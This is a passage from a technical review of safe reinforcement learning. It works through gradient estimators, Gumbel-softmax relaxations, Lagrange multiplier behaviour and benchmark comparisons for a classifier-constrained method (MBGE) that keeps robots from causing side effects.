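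The last expression is again an average over trajectories, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. P_θ(τ) is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms contain θ. The transition terms therefore have zero gradient with respect to θ, so the estimator needs no transition model.

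Subtracting a constant from Ĉ leaves the average unchanged. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log P is zero, and so is the average of any constant times it. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call such a constant a baseline and recommend using one to reduce variance. Low and colleagues use the limit d as the baseline, which gives

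$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\hat C(\tau)-d\bigr)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the classifier gives a trajectory a 0.90 probability of harm. The update then makes every action in that trajectory less likely, with a weight of 0.85 before multiplying by λ. If the probability is instead 0.02, the update makes every action slightly more likely, with a weight of 0.03.

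*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimator applies to discrete as well as continuous variables and is unbiased under suitable conditions. It uses only the value of Ĉ, not its derivative, so a person's yes-or-no labels could replace Ĉ if someone could label every training trajectory. The estimator can fail when θ determines which outcomes are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2, but the estimator averages −1/2 because it misses the new values that become possible as θ grows. Normal and softmax policies avoid this problem because they give every action some probability whatever θ is.

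In practice, the problem is the variance of the gradient estimate. Schulman and colleagues note that this variance often grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled, and a trajectory of 100 steps with two-dimensional actions has 200. Errors in the classifier add more noise. The multiplier λ scales all of this noise, so when λ rises in response to a violation, the policy update becomes noisier.

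Low and colleagues also object that the estimator assigns blame to every action in a trajectory, which they call over-correction. If a robot makes six moves and three of them cross the carpet, the update makes all six less likely, including the three on bare floor. This is another source of variance rather than a bias, because updates to an action that doesn't affect the verdict cancel out over enough trajectories, though a single batch may contain far too few.

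### Differentiating the trajectory

To draw an action from a normal distribution with mean μ_θ(s) and standard deviation σ_θ(s), a program can draw ε from the standard normal distribution and compute

$$a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\epsilon_t .$$

The action is still random, but once ε is known it is an ordinary differentiable function of θ. Rewriting a random draw in this way is called reparameterisation. The transition model allows the same step for the environment:

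$$s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_t .$$

If the model predicts a next position of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a draw of ξ = 0.7 gives 2.07. Given the starting state and all the noise, the entire trajectory is now a function of θ, and so is the classifier's output. The distribution of the noise does not involve θ, so the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\hat C(\tau)] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\xi}[\hat C(s_0,\theta,\epsilon,\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\xi}[\nabla_\theta \hat C(s_0,\theta,\epsilon,\xi)].$$

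This is the pathwise estimator. For each sampled trajectory, it measures how the predicted harm would change if θ were slightly different and the noise stayed the same.

Schulman and colleagues describe such calculations with a stochastic computation graph. The graph has input nodes, such as θ; deterministic nodes, which compute a function of earlier nodes; and stochastic nodes, which draw a random value that depends on earlier nodes. Backpropagation cannot pass through a stochastic node. In the original form of the problem, every action and every next state is a stochastic node, so they block every path from θ to Ĉ. Reparameterisation moves the randomness to separate inputs, ε and ξ. Every node between θ and Ĉ is then deterministic, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient of Ĉ with respect to θ.

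The chain rule gives the derivative step by step. Write f for the function that computes the next state and π for the function that computes the action, each with its noise fixed. Subscripts mark derivatives, so f_a is the change in the next state per unit change in the action. Starting from ds_0/dθ = 0,

$$\frac{da_t}{d\theta} = \pi_\theta + \pi_s\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = f_s\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + f_a\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

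A change in θ alters the action directly, and it also alters the state that the action responds to. Both effects carry over to the next state. The classifier then combines them:

$$\frac{d\hat C}{d\theta} = \sum_t\left(\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\right).$$

This sum shows why the method can handle harm that depends on history. The effects of small changes to each state on the classifier's output add up to first order, as they do for any differentiable function, even though the output itself is not a sum over steps. Each derivative ∂Ĉ/∂s_t depends on the rest of the trajectory because it is backpropagated through the recurrent network's hidden states.

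A policy network has thousands of parameters, and the forward recursion would have to carry a derivative for each of them. Backpropagation runs from the end of the trajectory instead. Let g_t be the total effect on Ĉ of a small change in s_t, including its effect on all later steps. Then

$$g_t = \frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial a_t}\,\pi_s + g_{t+1}\,(f_s + f_a\pi_s), \qquad \frac{d\hat C}{d\theta} = \sum_t\left(\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial a_t} + g_{t+1}f_a\right)\pi_\theta .$$

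Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) derived the same kind of recursion for rewards in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*. MBGE replaces the reward's derivatives with the classifier's.

A year later, Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, passed a classifier's gradient through the environment for a different purpose, to train an agent to imitate an expert. The classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. Without a model of the environment, the classifier's derivative with respect to the action stops at the sampling step, and its derivative with respect to the state is discarded. Reparameterising the policy recovers the action derivative, and a learned transition model recovers the state derivative. With four expert demonstrations, their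 one-legged robot earned a reward of about 3,670, a small gain over the 3,614 earned with the earlier method that used the score-function estimator. Baram and colleagues also report that their method needed relatively few interactions with the environment.

In both earlier methods, the agent learns its transition model, while Low and colleagues assume that the model is known. A learned model's errors build up when it predicts many steps ahead. Heess and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the states from real trajectories and using the model only for its derivatives. They then have to infer the noise ξ. If the model predicted a mean of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the real next state was 2.07, ξ must have been 0.7. Errors in the derivatives can still build up, because the recursion multiplies the derivatives together at every step.

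### A worked example with two steps

Suppose a robot starts at position s_0 = 0 and moves twice, with

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = \theta + 0.1\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \hat C = \mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(2(s_2-1)\bigr).$$

The policy has one parameter, θ, the average length of a move. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^{−x}), converts any number x into a probability that increases with x, so the classifier predicts more harm the further right the robot ends up. The limit is d = 0.05, and θ is currently 0.5.

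Here f_s, f_a and π_θ are all 1 and π_s is 0, so ds_1/dθ = 1 and ds_2/dθ = 2. Lengthening both moves by 0.01 shifts the final position by 0.02. The derivative of the sigmoid is Ĉ(1 − Ĉ), so the pathwise estimate is 2 × 2 × Ĉ(1 − Ĉ), or 4Ĉ(1 − Ĉ).

The score-function estimator uses the derivative of log π with respect to θ, which is (a_t − θ)/0.1² = 10ε_t. Its estimate is therefore (Ĉ − 0.05) × 10(ε_0 + ε_1). The table compares the two estimators on four equally weighted pairs of noise values, used in place of the full normal distribution.

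| ε_0, ε_1 | s_2 | Ĉ | Pathwise estimate | Score-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.599 | 0.96 | 10.97 |
| 1, −1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.401 | 0.96 | −7.03 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The averages agree almost exactly, and the small difference would disappear with the full normal distribution. Any one of the four pathwise estimates would approximate the gradient well, but a single score-function estimate might be eleven times too large, zero, or negative. A negative estimate would make the safety term push the robot further towards harm.

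The average of Ĉ would be a better baseline than the limit d. At θ = 0.5 the average is 0.5, and subtracting it instead of d = 0.05 changes the four estimates to 1.97, 0, 0 and 1.97. Schulman and colleagues recommend the average outcome as a baseline for this reason. Because d is close to the average only when the policy is close to the limit, it is a poor choice when the policy is causing a lot of harm, which is when the safety term matters most.

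Making the policy less random makes the score-function estimates noisier. If the noise in each move shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the pathwise estimates all approach 1, but the score-function estimates become 92, 0, 0 and −88. A policy often becomes less random as it learns, so score-function estimates of its safety gradient can get noisier during training.

The score-function estimator also includes moves that cannot affect Ĉ. In the example, this happens if the robot makes a third move, a_2, after the classifier has evaluated s_2. The pathwise estimator gives a_2 a derivative of exactly zero, but the score-function estimator includes it in the sum. For the noise pair (1, 1), the estimate rises from 10.97 to 16.46 if ε_2 = 1 and falls to 5.49 if ε_2 = −1. The added term averages to zero, but each irrelevant move increases the variance of the estimate.

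The classifier takes only the final position as input, so its direct derivative with respect to each action is zero. The gradient must therefore pass through the transition model, s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, to reach the policy. Otherwise, the estimate would be zero for every trajectory, and the policy would never learn to shorten its moves.

### Why the classifier has to be smooth

The pathwise estimator requires Ĉ to be a continuous function of θ for any fixed noise, but actual harm is often discontinuous. Suppose the robot breaks something whenever s_2 is above 1, so C is 1 above that threshold and 0 below it. A tiny change in θ almost never moves a particular trajectory across the threshold, so the derivative of C is zero nearly everywhere, and so is the pathwise estimate. But the true probability of harm rises at a rate of about 5.6 per unit of θ at θ = 0.5. The score-function estimator can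 estimate this slope from the yes-or-no outcomes. The pathwise estimator works here only if a classifier replaces the jump with a gradual rise.

Choosing how gradual to make the rise involves a compromise. Replacing the 2 in the classifier with a steepness k gives Ĉ = sigmoid(k(s_2 − 1)). For normally distributed noise, the next table shows the true gradient of the classifier's average output at θ = 0.5 and the standard deviation of a single estimate of that gradient.

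| Steepness k | True gradient | Pathwise standard deviation | Score-function standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

The pathwise estimator is more than two hundred times as precise as the other estimator at k = 2, but noisier at k = 100. At k = 100, most trajectories end too far from the line for a small change to matter and give an estimate near zero, while a few land almost on it and give estimates of up to 50. Mohamed and colleagues found the same reversal with other functions and conclude that no ranking of the estimators holds in every case. They add that the ranking can change during learning if the function itself is learned.

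The smoother classifier, with k = 2, is easier to use but less faithful. Its gradient of predicted harm is less than a fifth of the gradient of actual harm, though it points in the right direction and the multiplier can rise to compensate. A classifier that learns a sharp rule from many labels, such as "four or more steps in the zone", will tend to become steep because that lowers its training loss. The pathwise estimator may therefore become noisier as the classifier becomes more accurate.

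Low and colleagues argue that the pathwise estimator can target the time steps that matter most, because the classifier's derivative differs from step to step. The derivative measures how much a small change at a step would alter the classifier's output, which is not always the same as how much the step contributed to the harm. If the classifier labels a position deep inside the dirty zone as dirty with near certainty, moving that position by a centimetre barely changes the output, and the step gets almost no gradient. Steps near the edge of the zone get most of the gradient, which is usually enough to push a path out of the zone gradually, starting from the edge.

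Episodes of varying length can also break continuity. If an episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, a small change in θ may add or remove a step, and the classifier's output may jump. The pathwise estimator ignores such jumps. Running every episode for the same number of steps avoids them.

### Saturation

When the classifier is nearly certain, its gradient almost vanishes. At θ = 2 and without noise, the robot in the example ends at s_2 = 4. The classifier gives a 0.9975 probability of harm, and the gradient 4Ĉ(1 − Ĉ) is 0.0099, about a hundredth of its value at θ = 0.5. The safety term therefore barely corrects a policy that causes harm almost every time.

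Changing the estimator would not help, because the surface itself is flat. At θ = 2 with the original noise, the score-function estimates for the four noise pairs are 18.97, 0, 0 and −18.93. They average 0.01, which is the same tiny gradient, but with much higher variance.

A rising multiplier can make up for a small gradient, but only slowly. Suppose the reward grows by 0.5 per unit of θ. At θ = 2, the safety term outweighs it only when λ exceeds 0.5/0.0099, or about 51. Low and colleagues raised the multiplier in their navigation task at a learning rate of 0.003. At that rate, going from 1 to 51 would take about 17,500 rounds, but their training lasted 5,000. Once the policy moved back to where the gradient is large, λ would be about twenty times the 2.6 that holds the policy at the limit, so the policy would overshoot and become too cautious.

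They recommend two precautions. One is regularisation, such as the dropout used in training the classifier, to avoid outputs such as 0.9999. In the two-step task, that output would reduce the gradient to 0.0004. The other is to start the multiplier above zero (they use 1) so that the policy doesn't quickly settle in a harmful region where the gradient is tiny.

The two-step task shows how the starting value of λ can help. The policy begins at θ = 0, where Ĉ is 0.12. If λ starts at 1, θ stops near 0.06, where the gradients of the reward and the safety term cancel and Ĉ is 0.15. λ can then rise to 2.6 and bring Ĉ down to the limit. If λ starts at 0, nothing opposes the reward at first, and θ may pass the steep part of the curve before λ is large enough to stop it.

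A starting value of 1 is still arbitrary. If the reward grew by 5 per unit of θ instead of 0.5, a multiplier of 1 could not stop the policy at any θ, since the safety gradient in this example never exceeds 1. Even at the original reward, a multiplier of 1 is too weak for any θ above 0.94, so it cannot bring back a policy that is already in the flat region. The designer must either know roughly how large the reward gradient is or rescale it.

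Another remedy is to constrain the average of −ln(1 − Ĉ) instead of the average of Ĉ. This quantity rises without limit as Ĉ approaches 1, and its gradient at θ = 2 is 3.99 instead of 0.0099. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), a follow-up that drops the transition model, rewrites the constraint in terms of log-probabilities to get a better gradient estimate. A policy that keeps the average of −ln(1 − Ĉ) below −ln 0.95 also keeps the average of Ĉ below 0.05, but the new constraint can be much stricter than the original. A trajectory with Ĉ = 0.9975 has a value of 6.0, and the limit on the average is 0.051, so the new constraint allows about one such trajectory in 117, while the original allows about one in 20.

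Saturation also limits what can be proved. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) train a drone with a multiplier and pass safety gradients through a differentiable simulator. Their cost comes from a formula for the distance to obstacles, not a classifier. They prove that the multiplier stays bounded and that training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit or come arbitrarily close to meeting it. The proof assumes that the size of the safety cost's gradient stays above a fixed positive value whenever the cost is over the limit or just below it, which a saturated classifier can violate.

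A saturated classifier can satisfy this assumption and still make the result useless in practice. If θ can't go above 2 in the two-step task, the gradient never falls below 0.0099 in the harmful region, which satisfies that part of the assumption, but the multiplier may have to reach 51 before the policy turns back. Tan and colleagues deliberately flatten their cost deep inside an obstacle so that a few severe collisions don't dominate the update. If a cost has no flat region, its largest violations can destabilise training.

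### The full training loop

Low and colleagues give the equations and settings for MBGE without listing it as an algorithm. Put in order, the steps are as follows.

**Preparation**

1. Train the classifier Ĉ on labelled trajectories from an agent trained for reward alone, and then freeze its weights.
2. Create a new policy network with parameters θ, and set each multiplier λ_i to 1.

**Each round of training**

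1. Draw starting states and noise values ε and ξ for a batch of trajectories.
2. Run the policy and the transition model together, computing each action and next state from the noise, and keep the computation graph.
3. Feed each trajectory to the classifier and average its outputs to estimate J_Ĉi, the predicted share of trajectories in category i.
4. Backpropagate from the classifier's outputs through the transitions and the policy, and average over the batch. This gives the safety gradient g_i for each category.
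5. Compute the reward gradient g_R with PPO, from the recorded rewards and a separate network that estimates future reward.
6. Update the policy with step size α:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Bigl(g_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i\Bigr).$$

7. Update each multiplier by the ordinary rule, with J_Ĉi in place of the measured cost.

The navigation and heating tasks each have one limit, so they need only one safety term, in which Ĉ is 1 minus the predicted probability of "none" and d is 0.05. The policy's learning rate was 0.0003 in every task. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.0003 in the two grid worlds, 0.003 for navigation and 0.005 for heating. A policy that caused side effects in every navigation episode would therefore raise the multiplier by only about 0.003 per round. Training took 1,000 rounds in the grid worlds and 5,000 in the continuous tasks.

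Only the safety term passes through the joined graph. Low and colleagues know the reward and transition functions, so they could have differentiated the reward the same way, but PPO worked better. The published results therefore cover pathwise gradients only for the constraint. By contrast, Tan and colleagues pass both terms through their simulator.

Schulman and colleagues prove that a gradient can combine score-function terms with pathwise terms, and they show how to compute both in one backward pass by differentiating a surrogate function. In MBGE, this function would be PPO's usual objective minus λĈ. PPO's objective treats the recorded states and actions as constants, so θ enters only through the action probabilities, whereas in λĈ the states and actions are functions of θ. PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch. After each update, the program must recompute the trajectories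 for λĈ because the stored ones came from the old θ, but it can reuse the noise.

The classifier must stay differentiable after its weights are frozen, because backpropagation runs through it to reach the trajectory. The update changes only θ. If it also changed the classifier, the easiest way to reduce predicted harm would be to make the classifier predict less of it. With discrete actions or states, a relaxed sample must replace the ordinary one, because a small change in θ cannot produce a small change in a choice between separate options.

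Baram and colleagues retrain their classifier throughout because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Labelling the new data takes little effort, since each label only records whether the behaviour came from the agent or the expert. In MBGE, someone would have to inspect a trajectory for side effects to produce each new label. Low and colleagues describe no retraining while the policy learns, so the classifier is trained to detect harm only on the earlier agent's trajectories.

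## Discrete states and actions

In a grid world, a robot chooses one of a few actions and lands in one of a few cells, so it cannot make a move 1% longer. The pathwise estimator measures how predicted harm responds to small changes in the actions, and such changes are impossible here.

Suppose a robot's policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A program can sample an action by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and going left if u is below 0.7. If u stays fixed and the probability of going left rises to 0.71, the robot almost always takes the same action. The derivative of the action with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through the sampled action gives a zero gradient.

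### Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-max trick is another way to draw the same sample. For each option i, the program draws u_i uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), and adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability π_i. It then picks the option with the highest total, so each option i is chosen with probability π_i. This moves the randomness into a separate input, as reparameterisation does for a normal distribution. However, picking the highest total is still discontinuous, as *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes when it uses the trick to choose the next reaction in a simulator.

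Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the jump with a softmax. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same relaxation independently. If (1, 0) stands for left and (0, 1) for right, the soft sample has the entries

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((\ln \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\bigr)} ,$$

where τ is now a temperature, not a trajectory. With noise of 0.5 for left and 0 for right, the totals are 0.14 and −1.20, so an ordinary sample would be (1, 0). The soft sample is about (0.79, 0.21) at temperature 1 and almost exactly (1, 0) at 0.1. At any temperature above zero, a small change in the probabilities changes the soft sample slightly, so backpropagation has a derivative to use.

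### Bias and variance

The temperature trades bias against variance. Suppose going left is harmful and going right is not, so that predicted harm is simply the first entry of the sample. The true gradient of expected harm with respect to ln(π_left/π_right) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The soft sample estimates it as y(1 − y)/τ, where y is the first entry. Averaging over the noise gives these values:

| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
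|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 1.86 |

At temperature 1, the relaxation's estimate varies little but is about a quarter too small. At temperature 0.1, it is nearly right on average, but most samples give almost zero and a few near-ties give values as high as 2.5. The score-function estimator averages exactly 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the relaxation has no clear advantage for a single choice. Its advantage has to come from long trajectories, where the score-function estimator accumulates noise from every action.

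Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training to a small value above zero. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) warns that the temperature may need tuning for each application.

### A blend of two cells

If the next state is also random, the same formula gives a soft sample of it, such as 79% of one cell and 21% of another. A robot is never in such a mixed state, but the rest of the computation must be able to take it as input. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) states the general requirement that the relaxed function be defined on every blend, not only on the pure options. If the transition model is a table of probabilities, the obvious extension is to average the table's rows with the same weights.

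A safety classifier has no such obvious extension, because it was trained on whole cells. Its output on a blend is unreliable and depends on how the designer encoded the cells. In the box-pushing task of Saisubramanian and colleagues, surface type 1 causes a severe side effect and type 2 a mild one. If bare floor has code 0 and the network takes the code as a single number, an equal blend of bare floor and the mild surface has code 1, the code for the severe surface. Giving each surface type its own input avoids this problem, but the classifier still receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

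Lowering the temperature reduces the problem. As τ approaches zero, the average gradient for a single choice depends only on the difference in predicted harm between the real outcomes, and not on the classifier's predictions between them. However, lowering the temperature also increases the variance, as shown in the table above.

### The straight-through version

The straight-through version keeps blends out of the forward calculation by rounding the soft sample to a single option, so the robot takes a real action and enters a real cell, which is then evaluated. Only the backward pass uses the derivative of the soft sample. Jang and colleagues recommend this version when the system needs a discrete choice, as in reinforcement learning with discrete actions. In their image-modelling test with categorical variables, the straight-through version did somewhat worse than the fully soft one, with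 a loss of 107.8 against 101.5, while the score-function estimator had a loss of 110.6.

Rounding also biases the gradient. Suppose a safety classifier's output rises from 0.007 on bare floor to 0.993 on the carpet, following sigmoid(10(y − 0.5)) as the blend y goes from 0 to 1. The correct gradient depends on the difference, 0.987. The straight-through version uses the slope at one end or the other, which is only 0.066 because the classifier is again saturated there. At a low temperature, it therefore gives about 7% of the correct gradient on average. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows more generally that the mismatch between the rounded and soft samples leaves a bias even as the temperature goes to zero.

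Low and colleagues' formula for MBGE rounds the soft sample and has no temperature, so it is equivalent to straight-through Gumbel-Softmax at temperature 1. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested this setting in grid worlds with several cooperating agents. On 8×8 grids, it did about as well as four alternatives. On a 15×15 grid with four agents, a lower fixed temperature raised the best return from 0.33 to 0.46. A newer estimator, which replaces the Gumbel noise with fixed adjustments, reached 0.48 on that grid and raised the return of four warehouse robots from 2.68 to 4.16, but took about 2.5 times as long to compute. Lowering the temperature gradually, as Jang and colleagues do, usually gave the worst results.

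These agents differentiated a learned estimate of future reward rather than a trajectory classifier, so the figures don't carry over directly to MBGE, but they do suggest that a better estimator could improve MBGE on harder grids. There is still a trade-off between bias and variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) examined ReinMax, which is less biased than the basic straight-through method, and found a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through method in one image model. The paper's own variants reduce the variance but are more biased than ReinMax in practice.

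### Box-pushing and driving

Low and colleagues tested MBGE on two tasks from Saisubramanian and colleagues. In box-pushing, a robot fetches a box and takes it to a goal, and moving the box over certain surfaces causes side effects. In driving, side effects occur when a car goes fast near a puddle or a pedestrian. Each task has five versions with different layouts, all on a 15×15 grid. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, and each evaluation used 100 separate test trajectories.

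Harm in both tasks depends on single steps, so the classifier judged each step separately. MBGE used the classifier's gradient, while the model-free multiplier method used only the classifier's output, as a cost per step. The third method, the planner of Saisubramanian and colleagues, learned a numeric penalty from strict approval feedback. To compare all three, Low and colleagues counted 5 for each mild side effect and 10 for each severe one. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

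| Task and method | Reward | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, MBGE | −26.80 ± 0.89 | 0.30 ± 0.72 |
| Box-pushing, model-free multiplier | −28.29 ± 1.92 | 59.00 ± 10.95 |
| Box-pushing, planner | −30.43 ± 2.29 | 0.76 ± 3.40 |
| Driving, MBGE | −25.78 ± 1.01 | 2.97 ± 6.61 |
| Driving, model-free multiplier | −28.10 ± 0.98 | 5.10 ± 7.46 |
| Driving, planner | −26.59 ± 0.46 | 8.24 ± 8.75 |

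MBGE has the best average in every column, but only some of the differences are convincing. In box-pushing, it clearly caused less harm than the model-free method, whose penalty of 59 corresponds to six to twelve harmful steps per episode. It also earned noticeably more reward than the planner. Low and colleagues say the planner caused "significantly higher" side effects in this task, but the two methods' averages differ by 0.46 and the planner's standard deviation is 3.40.

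In driving, the penalties of all three methods overlap heavily. The paper describes MBGE's average as very small, yet 2.97 is equivalent to a mild side effect in three episodes out of five. MBGE's standard deviation is more than twice its average, and since penalties can't be negative, this means that many results were near zero and a few were much worse. The figures combine five layouts, so separate results for each layout would be needed to tell whether MBGE failed occasionally on all of them or regularly on one.

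The paper also mentions that MBGE met the constraint better than the other two methods in a grid-world test with history-dependent side effects, but the preprint's supplement gives no figures for this test. The published grid-world numbers therefore don't measure the harm that the trajectory classifier was designed to detect.

### Why the model-free method failed in box-pushing

Low and colleagues blame over-correction. The robot can cause harm only while it has the box, but the model-free method also changes how the robot behaves on its way to fetch it.

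In the table, MBGE's policies earned more reward on average and caused less harm than the model-free policies, so they score better at any multiplier. The model-free method therefore failed to find better policies that existed, and a multiplier that was too low does not fully explain the harm its policies caused.

It did not fail in driving, where its average penalty was lower than the planner's. This is probably because a car can avoid splashing by slowing down for one move, at one extra unit of cost, whereas a robot with a box may have to change a series of moves to get round a carpet. Randomly varying single actions will find a one-move improvement more easily than one that requires several changes.

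The failure may also not apply to model-free multiplier methods in general. If it received a cost at each step, PPO-Lagrangian could use its cost advantages to attribute little of the cost to the walk towards the box. The method that Low and colleagues describe is a weaker baseline than PPO-Lagrangian.

More recent results suggest that finding a safe route is hard for many of these methods. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained agents to cross a maze by moving up, down, left or right, with at most 5 steps allowed in costly areas. In a maze with one room, PPO and a similar algorithm with PID-controlled multipliers succeeded within the limit in over 80% of episodes by the end of training. With two or three rooms, most of the methods failed. Some agents stayed in corners, away from the costly areas, and others settled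 on poor routes. Every algorithm could reach the goal when the mazes had no costs.

Girstl and colleagues suspect poor exploration. Their own method, which learns separate predictions of reward and cost and applies the multiplier only when choosing an action, succeeded safely in over 60% of episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three. They tuned it for the task but left the competing methods at their default settings, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

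### The problem with a limit of zero

Low and colleagues chose grids on which the agent could avoid all side effects, and accordingly set the limit to zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat C_i(s_t,a_t) \le 0 .$$

No policy can satisfy this constraint, because the classifier's output is always above zero. The consequences below are derived from the update rule and are not findings of the paper.

Each round adds η times the predicted harm to the multiplier, so the method in effect trains with a penalty that can only grow.

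How much this matters depends on the length of training. If the classifier gives each of 30 harmless steps a 0.01 probability of harm, the total is 0.3, and at the published learning rate of 0.0003 the multiplier rises by only 0.09 over 1,000 rounds. Twelve harmful steps in every episode would raise it by 3.6 over the same period. The multiplier started at 1, so it probably stayed below 5 in these runs, and the experiment was close to training with a modest fixed penalty. The results show that the classifier's gradient can steer a policy away from harm, but not that the multiplier can hold harm at a chosen level, because the experiment set no achievable level.

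In a much longer run, the growing penalty would start to distort behaviour. At a multiplier of 1,000, each harmless step in the example would incur a penalty of 10 units, ten times the penalty for a move, and the robot would mainly try to finish quickly or to find inputs on which the classifier's output is slightly lower. Setting the limit slightly above the total for safe trajectories, such as at 0.5 here, would let the multiplier fall again once the policy is safe.

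### Solving small problems exactly

A designer who can list all the states may not need a multiplier or a gradient. Altman's linear program finds the best policy directly. Its unknowns are the numbers n(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. With starting probabilities b₀ and transition probabilities T, the program is

$$\max_{n\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,n(s,a)$$

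subject to

$$\sum_a n(s',a) = b_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,n(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,n(s,a) \le d .$$

In this equation, visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. The policy takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a) divided by the sum of n over all actions in s. In the fast/slow task with a limit of 0.3, the program immediately returns "fast 30% of the time", without the tie that makes multiplier methods oscillate. A limit of zero also works if safe actions have a cost of exactly zero, because the program sets n to zero for every harmful action.

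*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) extended this to harm that depends on history. The method learns a finite state controller, which moves between a few internal nodes as it processes a trajectory and labels the trajectory at the end. The linear program then has one unknown for each combination of node, state and action. The policy depends on the current node, so unlike MBGE's policy, it can account for how much damage it has already done.

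In their box-pushing task, a side effect was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. An eight-node controller trained on 75 labelled trajectories correctly classified 91% of 305 new ones. Training it took far fewer labels than the 200,000 used in the continuous tasks of Low and colleagues, but the designer had to supply a function that describes each step by its relevant features, such as whether the car is in a puddle. Such a function is hard to write for a side effect the designer did not foresee.

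With a limit of zero, the resulting policy caused no side effects in 10,000 simulated episodes, provided that it could give up 20% of the best return. When it could give up only 15%, the program found no solution. A solver for the exact formulation can report that a set of requirements is impossible, whereas a multiplier would keep rising.

In the same experiments, the planner that Low and colleagues used for comparison caused severe side effects in about 95% of episodes, even with a perfect model of them. The planner divides the permitted loss of reward among the states. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total allowance of 5, it may give up only 0.05 in any one state, so it can never wrap the box in a protective sheet, which would reduce the reward by 5. Some of MBGE's advantage over this planner may come from this per-state limit.

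An exact solution would have been a better point of comparison. The box-pushing grids have 225 cells, and the robot either has the box or doesn't, so the problem is a very small linear program with about 450 states and about 2,000 unknowns. Without its solution, readers can't tell how close MBGE's reward of −26.80 is to the best possible.

Each new object multiplies the number of states, which soon makes the approach impractical. If a box can be anywhere on the grid, the robot and one box have about 50,000 joint positions, and five actions give 250,000 unknowns. Two boxes give 57 million unknowns, and three give 13 billion. As a rule of thumb, solvers can handle a few million unknowns when each action leads to only a few states, so this example reaches the limit at around two boxes. An eight-node controller multiplies the number of unknowns by eight. Srivastava and colleagues tested nothing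 larger than a 15×15 grid and left continuous states to future work.

### What the scalability claim rests on

Low and colleagues call their method "highly scalable". They argue that it replaces tables with neural networks, so the program never has to list the states, and that it also handles continuous tasks, which the earlier planner cannot. This is a sound reason to expect it to scale better than a method that uses tables.

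But the paper does not measure scaling. Its grid worlds are the same size as the planner's own test problems, and it gives no results for a series of larger grids. It lists the hardware (a 16-core processor with 512 GB of memory) but reports no running times or memory use for any method. A convincing test would add boxes or enlarge the grid until the linear program fails, and compare MBGE with the exact optimum up to that point.

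## Continuous control and differentiable simulators

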